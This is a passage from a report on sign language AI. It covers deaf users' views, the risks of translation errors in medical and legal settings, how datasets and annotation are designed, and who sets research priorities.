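The case for machine signing is stronger when the text is short and predictable. Only a few details of a train announcement change, such as the station, platform, time and reason for a delay. Deaf signers can record and check the fixed part and each station name in advance, so the software only has to join the recordings correctly. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues consider transport announcements and pre-recorded information suitable for AI if deaf experts verify the quality.

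Machine-produced signing could also fill a real gap. Wasserroth and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 interpreters for some 80,000 people in Germany, and an interpreter is unlikely to be on the platform when a train is cancelled. Written announcements help less than hearing people may assume, because written German is a second language for many deaf people.

Signapse sells BSL and ASL translation, and its website, *AI Sign Language Translator*, lists Network Rail, several British train companies and three American airports among its customers. It won a National Transport Award with South Western Railway in 2026. The award suggests that the industry values the service, but it doesn't measure how many deaf passengers understand the signing.

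The German avatar shows the risk of this approach. Its sentences were also pre-recorded and about trains, yet it failed on some of the parts that matter most to a passenger, such as the city and the time. An avatar can lose mouthing or blur a handshape even when the original recording is correct, so Deaf people who don't know the announcement need to watch the finished video and report what they understood.

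Medicine leaflets are another candidate, and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim promotes signed versions in 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*. The text rarely changes, so experts could check a signed version once and many patients could use it. But a mistake in a number could lead someone to take the wrong dose, so the standard has to be much higher than for a platform change.

Signapse now also offers live signing for streams and events, and a chat product that turns any typed message into a signed video. Deaf experts can check the signing for a list of stations, but they can't check every message a customer might type, and a customer who doesn't sign won't know when the video is wrong.

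## What are the consequences for deaf users?

Software that translates signing reached ordinary phones only in August 2026, so few people have relied on it for anything important. Researchers have measured the errors such systems make, and deaf people have described what happens to them when access fails, but there is much less evidence of biased systems harming particular users. Deaf people's fears still deserve attention because they come from long experience of interpreters, captions and video links that hearing people chose for them.

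### What a global survey found

The widest attempt to record those views is *Nothing about us without us*, a 2025 survey by Katherine Atwell, Saki Imai and colleagues. The team contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups for deaf communities and handed out flyers at a university that specialises in deaf education. The online questionnaire came in ten written versions, which ChatGPT translated and native speakers checked. Respondents chose concerns and benefits from lists, said whether they thought sign language technology should be developed, and described the experiences behind their views. The team promised five dollars to the World Federation of the Deaf for each completed form.

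Between June 2024 and May 2025, 42 people replied. Twenty-one were deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing.

Of the 21 deaf respondents, 17 worried about hearing people making money from the technology, and 15 about how few deaf people lead or contribute to the work. Eleven ticked "system performance issues", which the questionnaire illustrated with systems that work worse for some users than for others. Only three of the 12 hard of hearing respondents ticked it, perhaps because captions already meet many of their needs. One of the 42 respondents had no concerns.

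Most respondents still wanted the technology. More than 80 per cent of both the deaf and hard of hearing groups hoped it would make services more widely available. When asked whether it should be developed, 13 deaf and eight hard of hearing people answered "yes", and one deaf person answered "no". The remaining 11 chose "other", and several explained their conditions. One wrote, "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step, I will say yes." Eight of the nine hearing respondents answered "yes".

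The team concludes that views may vary with region, and especially with the supply of interpreters. Some respondents feared that software would replace interpreters, while others hoped to use it where they had none. Nine mentioned shortages or limited access. One complained of exorbitant fees and said that they and their hearing children had gone without services. It makes sense that people who have interpreters would worry more about losing them. But the questionnaire didn't measure respondents' access to interpreters, and the paper doesn't compare support or concerns by region, so this conclusion rests on written comments.

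Of the 14 respondents who had lived in a country that legally recognises a sign language, seven saw deafness purely as a cultural identity, compared with six of the other 28. This is the closest the study comes to a regional comparison. The team suggests that people with this view may be more sceptical of the technology, but the evidence is mixed. Ten of the 13 who held it wanted the technology developed, a larger share than among those who saw deafness as both an identity and a disability (16 of 26). However, fewer of the 13 had become more positive about the technology through experience.

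### Whom the survey missed

About 15 of the 33 deaf and hard of hearing respondents came from North America, about six each from Africa and Europe, and fewer than three from Asia. People who had lived on several continents are divided between them in these counts. The team looked for people in South America but reports none. The youngest respondent was 26.

A written online form also excludes deaf people who lack internet access or can't read any of the languages offered, which in this case did not include Portuguese, Russian or Swahili. Some of these people might benefit most from a tool that spares them reading and typing. The team had to simplify the consent form after early feedback that it was difficult for people less comfortable with written language. An earlier US survey by Tran, Ladner and Bragg, *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* (2023), avoided this problem by giving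 every question in ASL video as well as English.

Thirteen of the 21 deaf respondents rated their signing at the highest level, so people who learned to sign late were probably underrepresented. The form had no question about race, so the answers can't show what Black signers think. All four researchers are hearing, as they acknowledge, and they collected the last reply more than a year before Google released SL2T. Each deaf respondent accounts for almost five percentage points in the results for that group. The survey is good evidence that these hopes and fears exist in several parts of the world, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

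### Misunderstanding in hospitals, courts and emergencies

Deaf people already face serious communication failures in medical settings. *Health Care Justice*, an article in the *Health and Human Rights Journal*, cites earlier research on the difficulties deaf patients have in emergency rooms. For a survivor of sexual violence, both the treatment and the legal record depend on communication with emergency room staff. SignHealth, a British deaf charity, describes interpreter requests that go unfulfilled and health information that is not available in BSL.

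Technology has sometimes made matters worse. Many hospitals use video remote interpreting, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen. One survey respondent described a friend with cancer who had to watch the screen while in extreme pain. *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (News 12 Westchester, August 2026) reported similar unease in New York State. These accounts show what is at stake if a hospital buys AI translation, although they are not evidence about AI translation itself.

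The errors researchers have measured could easily matter in such places. A deaf patient might sign "Should I stop taking the tablets?" to a phone, marking the question only with raised eyebrows. SHuBERT+ByT5, the model that preferred statements for almost every signed question, would probably favour "I should stop taking the tablets." A pharmacist may then assume that a doctor has already decided, and because the English is fluent, nothing would prompt the pharmacist to check. It is unknown whether SL2T makes this mistake.

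Live translation adds another risk. *ReSCUE* (2026) describes a system that translates continuous signing as it happens, and says users should know that the text may be wrong or may change. In a sign language that puts the negation after the word it negates, an early translation could mean the opposite of the final one. The paper advises against replacing qualified interpreters in safety-critical or legal settings without human oversight. *SignGPT* gives similar advice about its own system and warns that smooth signing can still have the wrong meaning.

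Glenn reported that Google's tool is limited to low-stakes use. This limit is sensible, but a deaf person who has an accident and has only a phone will use the tool anyway.

Safety filters may miss a deaf child's report of abuse. According to *Not What a Child Expressed* (2026), the filters in AI assistants for children work on text or on meaning derived from text, so signed video that never becomes text passes through them unchecked. If software translates the signing first, the filter checks only the translation, which may leave out something the child signed. For example, a child might assign an adult to a point in the signing space and show that the adult hit them. If the model loses track of that point, the filter may receive a sentence about someone being hit that doesn't identify who did it. Childline, the British helpline, uses a human BSL interpreter for its counselling.

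There is strong reason to expect harm, because sign language AI systems make errors, and errors in medical and legal settings can have serious consequences. No published account appears to trace a wrong treatment or legal decision to one of these systems. This is weak reassurance, because the first phone release was recent and a patient may never find out that the text on the screen was wrong.

### Signing the way a machine expects

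A user whose signing produces recognition errors will adapt by, for example, signing more slowly, choosing a more common sign or following English order. Some designs require users to change how they sign from the start. *Tap to Sign*, a set of slides on a study with 12 deaf participants, presents two simulated ways of entering text on a phone by signing. One works like speech dictation and the other like a walkie-talkie. The slides list the advantage of the second as "Recognition is easier because each word is isolated".

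Signing one word at a time rules out much of the grammar of ASL. The signer can't move a vehicle handshape past an upright finger, or keep the eyebrows raised through a whole question. "Did a car drive slowly past a person?" becomes something like CAR DRIVE SLOW PAST PERSON. If developers then train on recordings of people using the product, the next model learns from signing that people distorted to suit the previous one.

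SL2T accepts whole sentences, which removes the worst of this. But it still makes errors with depicting signs and fast fingerspelling, so its users have a reason to avoid depicting signs and fingerspell more slowly.

Viewers of machine-produced signing may have to adapt too. *Cripping AI* quotes the deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder, who observes that many deaf people have dealt with poor interpreting all their lives and may come to see avatar signing as "another signing style they'll have to put up with".

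Deaf users will probably adapt their signing to AI systems to some extent, but no study appears to have followed signers over time to measure this. Not all adaptation is harmful. Deaf people already adjust their signing to the person in front of them, and hearing people learned to speak clearly to their phones. Slowing down for a web search is a minor inconvenience. The burden is greater when a public service accepts only one way of signing, and some people have to adapt more than others. A user whose variety is common in the training data may not have to change anything, while an older Black signer from Louisiana may have to give up familiar signs to be understood.

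### Interpreters for some and software for others

Many laws require organisations to make their services accessible, and an avatar costs less than an interpreter. The person who chooses between them usually can't sign, so they can't judge the difference in quality. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which some deaf people get good human interpreting and others get inadequate automated tools. They want someone to monitor whether the technology leads to cuts in interpreting budgets.

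Companies often offer AI systems as "low-cost, large-scale replacements for human interpreters" to help clients meet accessibility rules, according to *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025). The publication warns that such tools often leave out deaf communities and threaten the already fragile status of sign languages. The European Union of the Deaf, which represents national associations, commissioned it, and the Italian, Irish and Czech deaf associations provided written contributions. A fellowship funded by Signly, a company that provides signed translations of web pages, paid for the project.

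That is evidence of a sales pitch, but it doesn't establish how many buyers accepted it. No published account appears to name an organisation that replaced an interpreter with an avatar or a translation app. Such cases would be hard to spot. A website owner who installs VLibras may never have intended to hire an interpreter, in which case the avatar adds some access, but the owner may also decide because of it that nothing more is necessary.

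Video remote interpreting is the closest precedent for interpreting software, and survey respondents disagreed about it. One was glad that more doctors' offices provide it, because booking an in-person interpreter can delay an appointment. Others complained that slow internet connections made it unusable. Because it still uses a human interpreter, a bad experience with it is little evidence of how people would find software.

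Even if AI translation improved, deaf users would still have reasons to want a human interpreter. In a survey of people who use ASL interpreting, the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting's *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* found almost as much concern about the social side of interpreting as about the quality of the technology. The social side includes the norms and habits of dealing with other people. For example, an interpreter can see that a patient looks confused and ask the doctor to explain again.

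The software is also unequally available, since Google's feature works only on recent phones and only in ASL. Many of the deaf people with the least access to interpreters neither own a suitable phone nor use ASL.

### Poor signing taken for the real language

Hearing people are easily misled about sign language technology. The "on-demand ASL interpreter" that Schenck promised translates in only one direction, so a deaf person has to read the reply. One survey respondent feared that hearing people would become less willing to accommodate deaf people, "thinking (wrongly) 'there's an app for that'". Other respondents expected that fewer hearing people would learn to sign.

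A beginner who copies a blank-faced avatar learns to sign yes/no questions without raised eyebrows, and has no way of knowing that something is missing. AI developers collect the homework videos that students post online, so if those students had learned from avatars, a later model would train on copies of an earlier one's errors. The linguists at Gallaudet University argue that developers who take such shortcuts also devalue the people who use ASL every day.

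The individual faults are well documented, but no one appears to have tested whether people who learn from avatars sign worse than those who learn from deaf teachers, or whether translation apps reduce enrolment in classes. The alternative to an avatar may be no teaching at all. A Canadian respondent reported that Ontario had added ASL to its high school curriculum but had nobody to teach it.

### The standing of minority varieties

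Only 78 of 193 countries legally recognise their national sign languages, according to a count cited in the survey. Regional and ethnic varieties have less protection, and a system that recognises and produces only the majority form could weaken them further. Stations, schools and clinics would all show the same signs. Signers of other varieties would get more errors and switch to the majority form, and their children would see the local one less often. Venade lists the exclusion of varieties among the risks of AI translation and asks developers to include regional and minority signing in their data.

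This is the most speculative of the five consequences. Researchers have shown that datasets leave varieties out, but not that any variety has lost users or respect because of AI. Regional BSL signs and Adamorobe Sign Language were already declining for reasons unrelated to software. A further decline would take years to show up, and researchers would struggle to separate the effect of avatars from that of schools and social media.

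Technology could also help deaf people. One respondent hoped it would make them more visible and help others see sign language as "a natural human language". A good dataset of a rare sign language variety might do the same for its signers, if they wanted one.

### What deaf users stand to gain

Google DeepMind reports that its own testers found signing in ASL with SL2T faster, more natural and "more delightful" than typing in English, but it doesn't give the number of testers or their speeds. The claim is plausible because many deaf people have a sign language as their first language and have to type in their second. Deaf people can now sign replies to hearing people in Live Transcribe, an app that shows speech as text, instead of typing them.

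TensorFlow's *American Sign Language fingerspelling recognition* (2023), an article about a Google dataset, gives an average of 57 words a minute for fingerspelled phrases, compared with a US average of 36 for typing on an on-screen keyboard. At those speeds, a 20-word message takes 21 seconds to spell and 33 to type. The averages come from different groups of people and leave out the time needed to correct the software's errors, so the real saving is probably smaller. Fingerspelling still requires the user to know the English words.

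Private uses like these avoid most of the dangers above. The user chooses to dictate, can check the text before sending it if they read English well enough, and can go back to typing. These uses don't replace interpreters, since few people would book one to search the web.

Imperfect access can greatly help someone who had none. One survey respondent wrote that automatic captions had changed their life, because they had ignored YouTube until its captions improved, and they expected machine signing to improve in the same way. Another distrusted all sign language technology after seeing how inaccurate captions were. The comparison between captions and machine signing is limited, because a hard of hearing viewer can often check a caption against some of the sound or the speaker's lips, while a deaf person watching an avatar may have nothing to check it against.

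The need is greatest where services are scarce. *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* reports that Kalimani, an educational app in Tanzania, has reached more than 5,600 learners, though this figure doesn't measure what they learned. The paper describes signed lessons that follow the school curriculum and work offline as particularly valuable. An app like this can use recordings of local signers, so it doesn't need a model that translates well.

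## What linguistic knowledge improves a dataset or a model?

Many biases in sign language AI enter before training, when a team decides whom to film, what to ask them to sign and how to label the recordings. Linguists who build corpora have worked on these decisions for decades. Their methods clearly produce better tests, but there is much less evidence that they produce better translation models.

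### Recording conversations and stories

Conversations are natural training data for a tool that people will use to talk to each other, but standard software can filter them out. *SignDATA* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes an open-source program that turns raw sign language videos into training data. The program is designed for clips of one signer and drops clips with more, so it would discard any footage of a conversation that shows both people. Filming each person with a separate camera and keeping the recordings in sync avoids this.

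Depicting signs are far more common in stories than in casual conversation, so a project needs both. Asking signers to retell a wordless cartoon is one way to collect stories without giving them an English sentence to follow.

### Choosing the signers

Ni and colleagues advise dataset creators to sample across regions and dialects and to set a minimum number of people for each. The same approach works for age, ethnicity and the age at which people learned to sign, but covering every combination takes many signers. Four regions, three age groups, two ethnic groups and two age-of-learning groups give 48 combinations. Five people in each would mean 240 signers, about as many as the BSL Corpus has.

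A team that can't recruit enough signers for every combination of characteristics can set a minimum number of signers for each characteristic separately, but it then has to check how the characteristics overlap. If all the Black signers in a dataset are over 60 and from Louisiana, nobody can tell whether a model's errors on their signing are related to ethnicity, age or region.

A recognition dataset should set a high minimum for people who learned to sign late, because fewer than 6 per cent of deaf children in the United States encounter a sign language in early childhood, according to *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation*.

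### Letting people use their own signs

ASL Citizen's contributors copied a sign from a video, while Sem-Lex prompted people with a concept and let them choose the sign. *Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models* (Yin, Carter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models trained on the copied signs performed on the freely chosen ones. It used pairs of signs that differ in one respect, such as ASL QUEEN and KING, which share a location and movement but have different handshapes. None of the test signs appeared in the training data.

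For each video, a model computes a list of numbers just before it names the sign. The team measured how similar these lists were when two people made the same sign and when they made the two different signs in a pair. They repeated this for ten random pairs of people and calculated:

t = (D_same − D_diff) / √(s²_same/N + s²_diff/N)

D is the average similarity, s² is its variance and N is the number of pairs of people. A high t means that the model distinguishes the two signs reliably, whoever makes them. The team counted a result as a success when t was statistically significant and higher than it was for an untrained copy of the model.

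On ASL Citizen, the landmark-based ST-GCN distinguished 81 per cent of the 259 pairs, and the video-based I3D distinguished 70 per cent. On Sem-Lex, they distinguished 49 and 45 per cent. The Sem-Lex test had only 71 pairs and different filming conditions, so copying can't account for the whole drop. But the team had excluded Sem-Lex variants that no longer formed a clean pair, so the test contained less variation than everyday signing.

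To collect regional signs, a project should prompt people with pictures or concepts and keep every sign they produce. Annotators should add any sign that is missing from the database.

### Lemma labels and variants

A lemma label, or ID-gloss, is a gloss that always refers to the same sign in a lexical database, whatever the sign means in context. For example, an annotator could use the label NOW for one ASL sign whether its English translation is "now", "currently" or "at present". A separate contextual gloss gives the sign's meaning in the sentence. Brown and colleagues use both kinds of gloss in their work on BSL.

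Lemma labels also let a dataset record variants. A two-handed and a one-handed form of the same sign can share a lemma label, with a code for each form. The Beijing and Shanghai signs for "enthusiastic" are different signs, so each needs its own lemma label, and the database can link both to the same meaning. A developer can then accept either sign as correct or train a model on both. Separate labels also let the developer check whether the model recognises one sign better than the other, which a single label would not allow.

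### One utterance, fully annotated

Linguists usually annotate video in ELAN, a program that shows rows of labels, called tiers, under the recording. Each label has a start and an end time, so labels on different tiers can overlap. This is how an annotator might record the ASL question "Did a car drive slowly past a person?", with invented times in seconds:

| Tier | Labels | What a model can learn |
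|---|---|---|
| Right hand | PERSON (0.0–0.5), CAR (0.6–1.1), depicting sign for a vehicle (1.3–2.8) | Which movement belongs to which sign, and where each sign starts and ends |
| Left hand | PERSON (0.0–0.5), CAR (0.6–1.1), depicting sign for an upright person (1.2–2.8) | The two hands can show different things at once |
| Depicting sign details | Vehicle moves slowly from left to right, close to the person, who faces it (1.3–2.8) | Path, speed, distance and whether the person could see the car |
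| Eyebrows | Raised, marking a yes/no question (0.0–2.8) | The sentence is a question |
| Eyes | Follow the right hand (1.3–2.8) | The signer is directing attention to the car |
| Mouth | Mouthing "car" (0.6–1.1), mouth gesture "mm" (1.3–2.8) | One mouth movement repeats a word, while the other means "at an unhurried pace" |
| Variant | Two-handed form of PERSON (0.0–0.5) | This form and the one-handed form are the same sign |
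| Translation | "Did a car drive slowly past a person?" (0.0–2.8) | The meaning of the whole |

A developer can train a sign language model to predict linguistic labels, such as eyebrow movements, as well as the translation. Training on subtitles alone does little to make the model use the signer's eyebrows. If the model must also predict eyebrow labels, ignoring the eyebrows increases its training error.

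Software can do part of the labeling. Ni and colleagues suggest using facial action units, a standard set of codes for facial muscle movements, which programs such as OpenFace detect automatically. These codes record that the eyebrows went up, but a fluent signer still has to label the function, because raised eyebrows can mark a yes/no question or an "if" clause in ASL, or just show surprise.

### What the 91 per cent result measured

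Linguists call properties such as handshape, location and movement the phonological features of a sign. A subheading in USC Viterbi's *New Language Technologies for American Sign Language* (2025), a university news article, reports 91 per cent accuracy "at computer recognition of signs". The article later specifies that these were isolated signs. Each test clip showed one sign, and the model chose from a list of 2,723.

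*The American Sign Language Knowledge Graph* (Kezar, Munikote and colleagues, 2024) assembles more than 71,000 facts about the form and meaning of ASL signs and English words from existing databases, and uses videos from ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex. In its best systems, one network estimates a sign's phonological features from pose landmarks, and a second uses those features to identify the sign.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
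|---|---|
| One network, from landmarks directly to the sign | 64 |
| The same network, which also predicts phonological features | 66 |
| Features first, then the closest match in the database | 81 |
| Features first, then a second network | 85 |
| Features first, then a second network pretrained on the collected facts | 86 or 92, depending on the pretraining method |

The best result in the abstract is 91 per cent. Every method in the table used the same landmarks, so the comparison is good evidence that linguistic structure helps with single signs. But the team divided the videos so that each sign appeared equally often in every part of the data. Unless it also put different signers in each part, some people appeared in both the training and test videos, which would make recognition easier.

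The gains are smaller outside this task. When the team applied the method to continuous ASL on YouTube, it chose the right topic out of ten for 36 per cent of videos, while always choosing the most common topic would have been right for 21 per cent. It was 14 per cent accurate at identifying aspects of the meaning of signs absent from its training data. None of these tests involved translation.

The benefit may also depend on how much data a model has. In *Improving Sign Recognition with Phonology*, Kezar, Thomason and Sehyr (2023) found that predicting phonological features along with the sign raised accuracy on WLASL by nearly nine points, compared with only two points for the same idea in the later study. WLASL has about ten videos per sign, while the later study had about 64, so expert knowledge may have made up for a shortage of examples. The studies also differ in other ways, and WLASL's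 faulty labels complicate the comparison.

Some phonological features, such as handshape, remain hard to recognise. *Improving Handshape Representations for Sign Language Processing* (Carbo and Nalisnick, 2025) presents a model that separates the shape of the hand from its movement over time. The model identified the correct handshape out of 37 in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for simpler methods.

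Models can also learn much of this structure without expert labels. *DINO Eats Geometry* (2026) introduced SignDEG, a model pretrained on unlabelled signing video. Classifiers built on it identified 16 phonological features with an average accuracy of 88 per cent on Sem-Lex and 92 per cent on ASL Citizen, compared with 79 and 85 per cent for SHuBERT. The classifiers still needed expert labels, but providing these takes far fewer people than labelling the pretraining video would. These averages aren't comparable with the handshape result, because many features have only a few possible values.

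### Separate inputs for hands, face and body

Yin and colleagues found that the landmark model distinguished 86 per cent of the pairs that differed in handshape, against 69 per cent for the video model. For pairs that differed in location, the video model distinguished 81 per cent and the landmark model 68 per cent. Software often adjusts landmarks for the person's position in the frame, which Yin and colleagues suggest can lose information about where on the body a sign is made. A version of I3D trained only on videos of general human actions distinguished 2 per cent of all the pairs.

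This is a reason to give a model both kinds of input, but the measured gain in continuous recognition is small. In the results that Ni and colleagues compiled, the best system on Phoenix14T combined video, landmarks and motion and got 17.9 per cent of glosses wrong, compared with 18.5 per cent for the best system that used only video. On CSL-Daily the figures were 24.1 and 24.5 per cent. The systems also differed in design, so the extra inputs may not explain even these gaps.

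Most leading systems don't treat facial expression or head position as a separate input, according to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues. Brown and colleagues cite a few studies in which facial information improved results. But SHuBERT's trouble with yes/no questions suggests that a separate input probably also needs labels that force the model to use it, such as an annotation tier for the eyebrows.

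### How much context a sentence needs

Translation datasets usually cut long videos into single sentences. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024) tested whether people could translate these sentences in isolation, as models must. Two deaf members of Tanzer's team, both fluent in ASL and English, translated 102 clips from How2Sign, each from a different video. They first saw each clip on its own, then added the previous clip, its English text and finally all the earlier English text.

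For 33.3 per cent of the clips, they could understand key details only after getting more context. These were the causes, and some clips had more than one:

| What made the isolated sentence unclear | Share of these clips (%) |
|---|---|
| Depicting signs that could refer to several things | 47 |
| Grammar that relies on context, such as omitted pronouns or unmarked tense | 38 |
| Rapid fingerspelling | 26 |
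| Acronyms | 9 |
| Ambiguous signs | 6 |
| Dialect signs | 6 |

In one clip, a fist moved back and forth, and only the earlier part of the video showed that it was holding an aeroplane's joystick. In another, the signer fingerspelled "basil" so quickly that several letters overlapped, after spelling it clearly the first time.

How often the two translators needed context depended heavily on who was signing. They rated how natural each clip was as ASL, from 0 to 2. They needed context for 73 per cent of the clips from the interpreter with the highest rating, 1.93, and 14 per cent of those from the interpreter with the lowest, 0.64. The lower-rated interpreter followed English closely, so a single sentence was easier to translate.

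BLEU scores were also higher for English-like signing. The translators scored 5.2 on isolated clips of the signer who signed most naturally and 39.5 on those of the signer who signed least naturally. A developer who tests on English-like signing will therefore get a much higher score without having a better model.

The sample was small, and the translators were authors who knew the purpose of the study. The one-third figure applies to instructional videos interpreted live from English. It may well be too low for conversations between deaf people, which have more natural signing, and for stories, which have more characters to keep track of.

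Dataset creators can deal with this easily by keeping whole videos and marking when each sentence starts and ends, instead of cutting the videos up. The problem is harder to solve in models. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that current translation systems handle only short stretches of video because longer ones take too much memory. Some researchers give the model earlier text instead, which improves scores. But earlier text also makes the next English sentence easier to guess, so they need to check that the gain disappears when they swap in the wrong video.

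### Setting pass criteria

A team can list the grammar its users will need and set a standard for each item, instead of relying on an average score. For an app that helps ASL signers at a clinic's reception desk, the list might look like this. The thresholds are examples, since the field has no agreed standard.

| What to test | Test items | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | The same signs, filmed once with raised eyebrows and once without | Both translations right in 95 of 100 pairs |
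| Negation | The same signs, with and without a headshake that negates them | Both translations right in 95 of 100 pairs |
| Signing space | Two people placed in the space, then one acting on the other | The right person does the action in 95 of 100 sentences |
| Numbers and fingerspelling | Dates, times and names of medicines | No errors in 99 of 100 sentences |
| Depicting signs | Accounts of how an injury happened | No important detail missing or wrong in 90 of 100 |

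A model has to get both members of a pair right. Otherwise, a model biased towards statements, like the one Karabüklü and colleagues tested, could get about half of the question items right without using the signer's eyebrows as a cue.

A larger test set also gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. If a system translates 45 of 50 sentences correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 79 to 96 per cent. With 360 right out of 400, the range narrows to about 87 to 93. These ranges assume that the sentences are independent, so 400 sentences from two signers would be much weaker evidence than 400 from 40.

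A model should meet the same criteria for every group of signers. Ni and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for left-handed signers where possible. Developers should also break results down by age, ethnicity, region and the age at which signers learned to sign, and the signers in the test must not appear in the training data. If the model fails for one group, developers should delay its release or narrow its use. Debiasing the training data afterwards is a poor substitute, since the methods that Atwell and colleagues tried barely closed the gap between men and women.

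Fluent deaf evaluators should check the test before they judge the system. In the How2Sign study, 5 per cent of the clips didn't contain the sentence in their English text. If an evaluator can't translate a clip using only the information the model gets, the team should add context or remove the clip. The evaluators should also include people from each group in the test. The How2Sign translators warned that their ratings of natural ASL might reflect the prestige of a "pure" form of the language. A panel of similar signers could mark down a legitimate variety for the same reason.

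### Documenting the result

Someone who downloads a dataset needs to know who signed and how the annotators worked to design such a test. Ni and colleagues reviewed what the creators of 54 datasets of single signs and 34 of continuous signing had published. About two-thirds clearly described the recording conditions. Only four of the 54 and two of the 34 fully described their annotation guidelines. Three of the 54 and none of the 34 clearly reported how often annotators agreed.

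One proposed remedy is the Sign-Language Datasheet, a template with 24 fields that dataset creators fill in and publish with the data. Its developers also urge creators to record each signer's age, gender, region, dialect and dominant hand, and to state the licence terms. No deaf community has reviewed the template, which its developers acknowledge is a serious weakness, and they plan an open call for comments.

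Documentation cannot fix a project that collected the wrong data. Before collecting any, a team should be able to name the sign language and the people its tool is for, and explain what those people would use it for. Deaf signers need to be on the team while they can still change the goal. The team should then choose data that resembles the intended use. The documentation should say whether each recording contains signing from an autocue, live interpreting or spontaneous conversation, and whether any interpreters are deaf or hearing. The dataset should also allow for several correct translations of the same sentence.

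### SignGPT

SignGPT, the British translation project, is trying to combine most of these practices. Sign linguists at University College London are working with computer vision researchers at Surrey and Oxford. The project aims to increase the amount of annotated BSL about tenfold by having software propose labels for people to correct.

The project's Visual Language Toolkit first divides continuous signing into separate signs. Its method has matched human judgements about sign boundaries with up to 85 per cent accuracy on some datasets. A second tool compares each segment with dictionary examples and suggests a label. Other tools detect blinks, headshakes, eyebrow movements and gaze direction. Annotators can open the results in ELAN. The project plans to release the software openly and to have qualified deaf translators judge its translations.

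If the software suggests only signs in its dictionary, a busy annotator may label a regional sign as its nearest match, and the new data will then omit the regional sign too. Tools for annotating pointing and other uses of space are still in development. Brown and colleagues describe the tools and the plan, so it is not yet known whether the extra labels will improve translation.

### Scale or annotation

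Annotation is too slow to match the quantity of web video. The labelled part of the BSL Corpus is roughly 19 hours long, while SL2T, which has the best published score for translating ASL, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of video without glosses.

Smaller systems show the same trend. Uni-Sign, a gloss-free model that used the CSL-News broadcasts, scored 26.4 BLEU on CSL-Daily, compared with 25.8 for the best gloss-based system in Ni and colleagues' tables. Those tables list several systems, including TwoStream-SLT, as both gloss-based and gloss-free, so they can't settle the wider argument.

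Expert annotation is most clearly worth its cost when it is used to test models. Karabüklü and colleagues could find the bias towards statements only because linguists had already marked the questions in their videos. A few hours of carefully labelled signing can reveal faults in a model trained on thousands of hours. The WLASL result suggests that annotation also helps when data is scarce, as it will be for most sign languages for years.

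The value of linguistic annotation for training large translation models is unproven. SL2T still makes errors with depicting signs despite its large amount of training video, which suggests that more video alone may not be enough, but this doesn't show that labels would fix the problem. No one appears to have published a direct comparison. A developer could run one by spending the same amount on two datasets, a small one with annotations for eyebrows and depicting signs and a much larger one with only translations, then training the same model on each and comparing the results for questions and depicting signs.

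## Who decides what is built, and on what terms?

In sign language AI, a hearing researcher who doesn't sign usually decides whether to spend the budget on annotating eyebrow movements or on collecting more video. Such researchers also tend to choose which problem to work on, based on what they think deaf people lack.

### What researchers assume deaf people need

Desai and colleagues audited 101 papers, reading each abstract and introduction to see how it justified the work. In 64 papers, the main reason was to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. The audit team, all deaf or hard of hearing, agree that such barriers are a central part of deaf life, but they object to the assumptions that often come with the argument.

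Many deaf people don't sign, often because nobody offered them a sign language as children. Some papers leave out this history when they call signing the natural or primary way that deaf people communicate. Other papers say that deaf and hearing people have no common language, but the two groups often share one, such as written English, and the obstacle is that a deaf person can't hear it spoken. One paper links communication barriers to loneliness and mental health problems. Desai and colleagues argue that this casts deaf people as deficient and in need of a technical fix, although most already have ways of dealing with hearing society, which new software will at first only supplement.

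These assumptions narrow the research. If researchers define the problem as deaf people's access to spoken language, the obvious product is a translator. Few of the 101 papers studied sign languages for their own sake. *Cripping AI* proposes other aims, such as signed wikis, dictionaries and systems that help hearing people learn to sign. These would shift some of the effort of communicating to hearing people.

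Desai and colleagues also cite a 2023 count by the linguist Carl Börstell, who found basic ableist terms in as many as 12 per cent of papers on sign language computing, twice the rate in linguistics papers. Counting words is a rough measure, since a paper can avoid all such terms and still treat deafness as a defect. Papers about communication barriers can also be careful. Desai and colleagues praise one that limited its claims to barriers in science education.

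Deaf people may be keener on translation than the audit implies. Kamikubo (2024), in *Including Disability in Datasets and AI Development*, surveyed 35 machine learning practitioners and 10 ASL signers. According to the summary of the later paper, *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, nine of the ten signers gave priority to real-time translation from signed to spoken languages. Only one chose sign language understanding, the most popular topic among the practitioners. Ten is a very small sample, but most respondents to the global survey also wanted the technology. The audit's criticism of how researchers describe deaf people and who sets the aims is therefore stronger than its criticism of the amount of translation research.

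### The lesson of the gloves

Since the 1990s, inventors have repeatedly built gloves with sensors that convert hand movements into text or speech. In 2016, two University of Washington students won a $10,000 prize for a pair called SignAloud, and linguists and ASL teachers at the university responded with a critical open letter.

Sign language gloves record nothing from the face, so they can't detect the raised eyebrows in "Did a car drive slowly past a person?" *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that developers market the gloves as translators although the gloves identify only fingerspelling or a very limited set of single signs. It adds that deaf people regard them as a form of audism, the belief that being able to hear makes a person superior. The signer has to wear equipment so that a hearing person can understand without any effort, and the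 glove doesn't help the signer understand the reply.

Google DeepMind cites sign-language gloves as a failed approach for the technical reason that sign languages are not "English on the hands". Its own model, SL2T, needs only a phone camera. But a user who holds the phone has to sign with the other hand, so deaf users still have to adapt somewhat. Live Transcribe does make the exchange two-way for deaf people who read English well.

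### Why consultation may not be enough

In 2019 Bragg and colleagues made "Involve Deaf team members throughout" the first of their calls to the field. Five years later Desai and colleagues argued that involvement was not enough. In their experience, hearing researchers often choose the idea and the team before inviting a deaf colleague, and sometimes they wait until they are writing up the results. By then it is too late to change who signed for the dataset or what the labels mean. Miako Villanueva, a linguist at Gallaudet University, says that the people who make decisions about data and labels must be deaf signers who take part in deaf communities.

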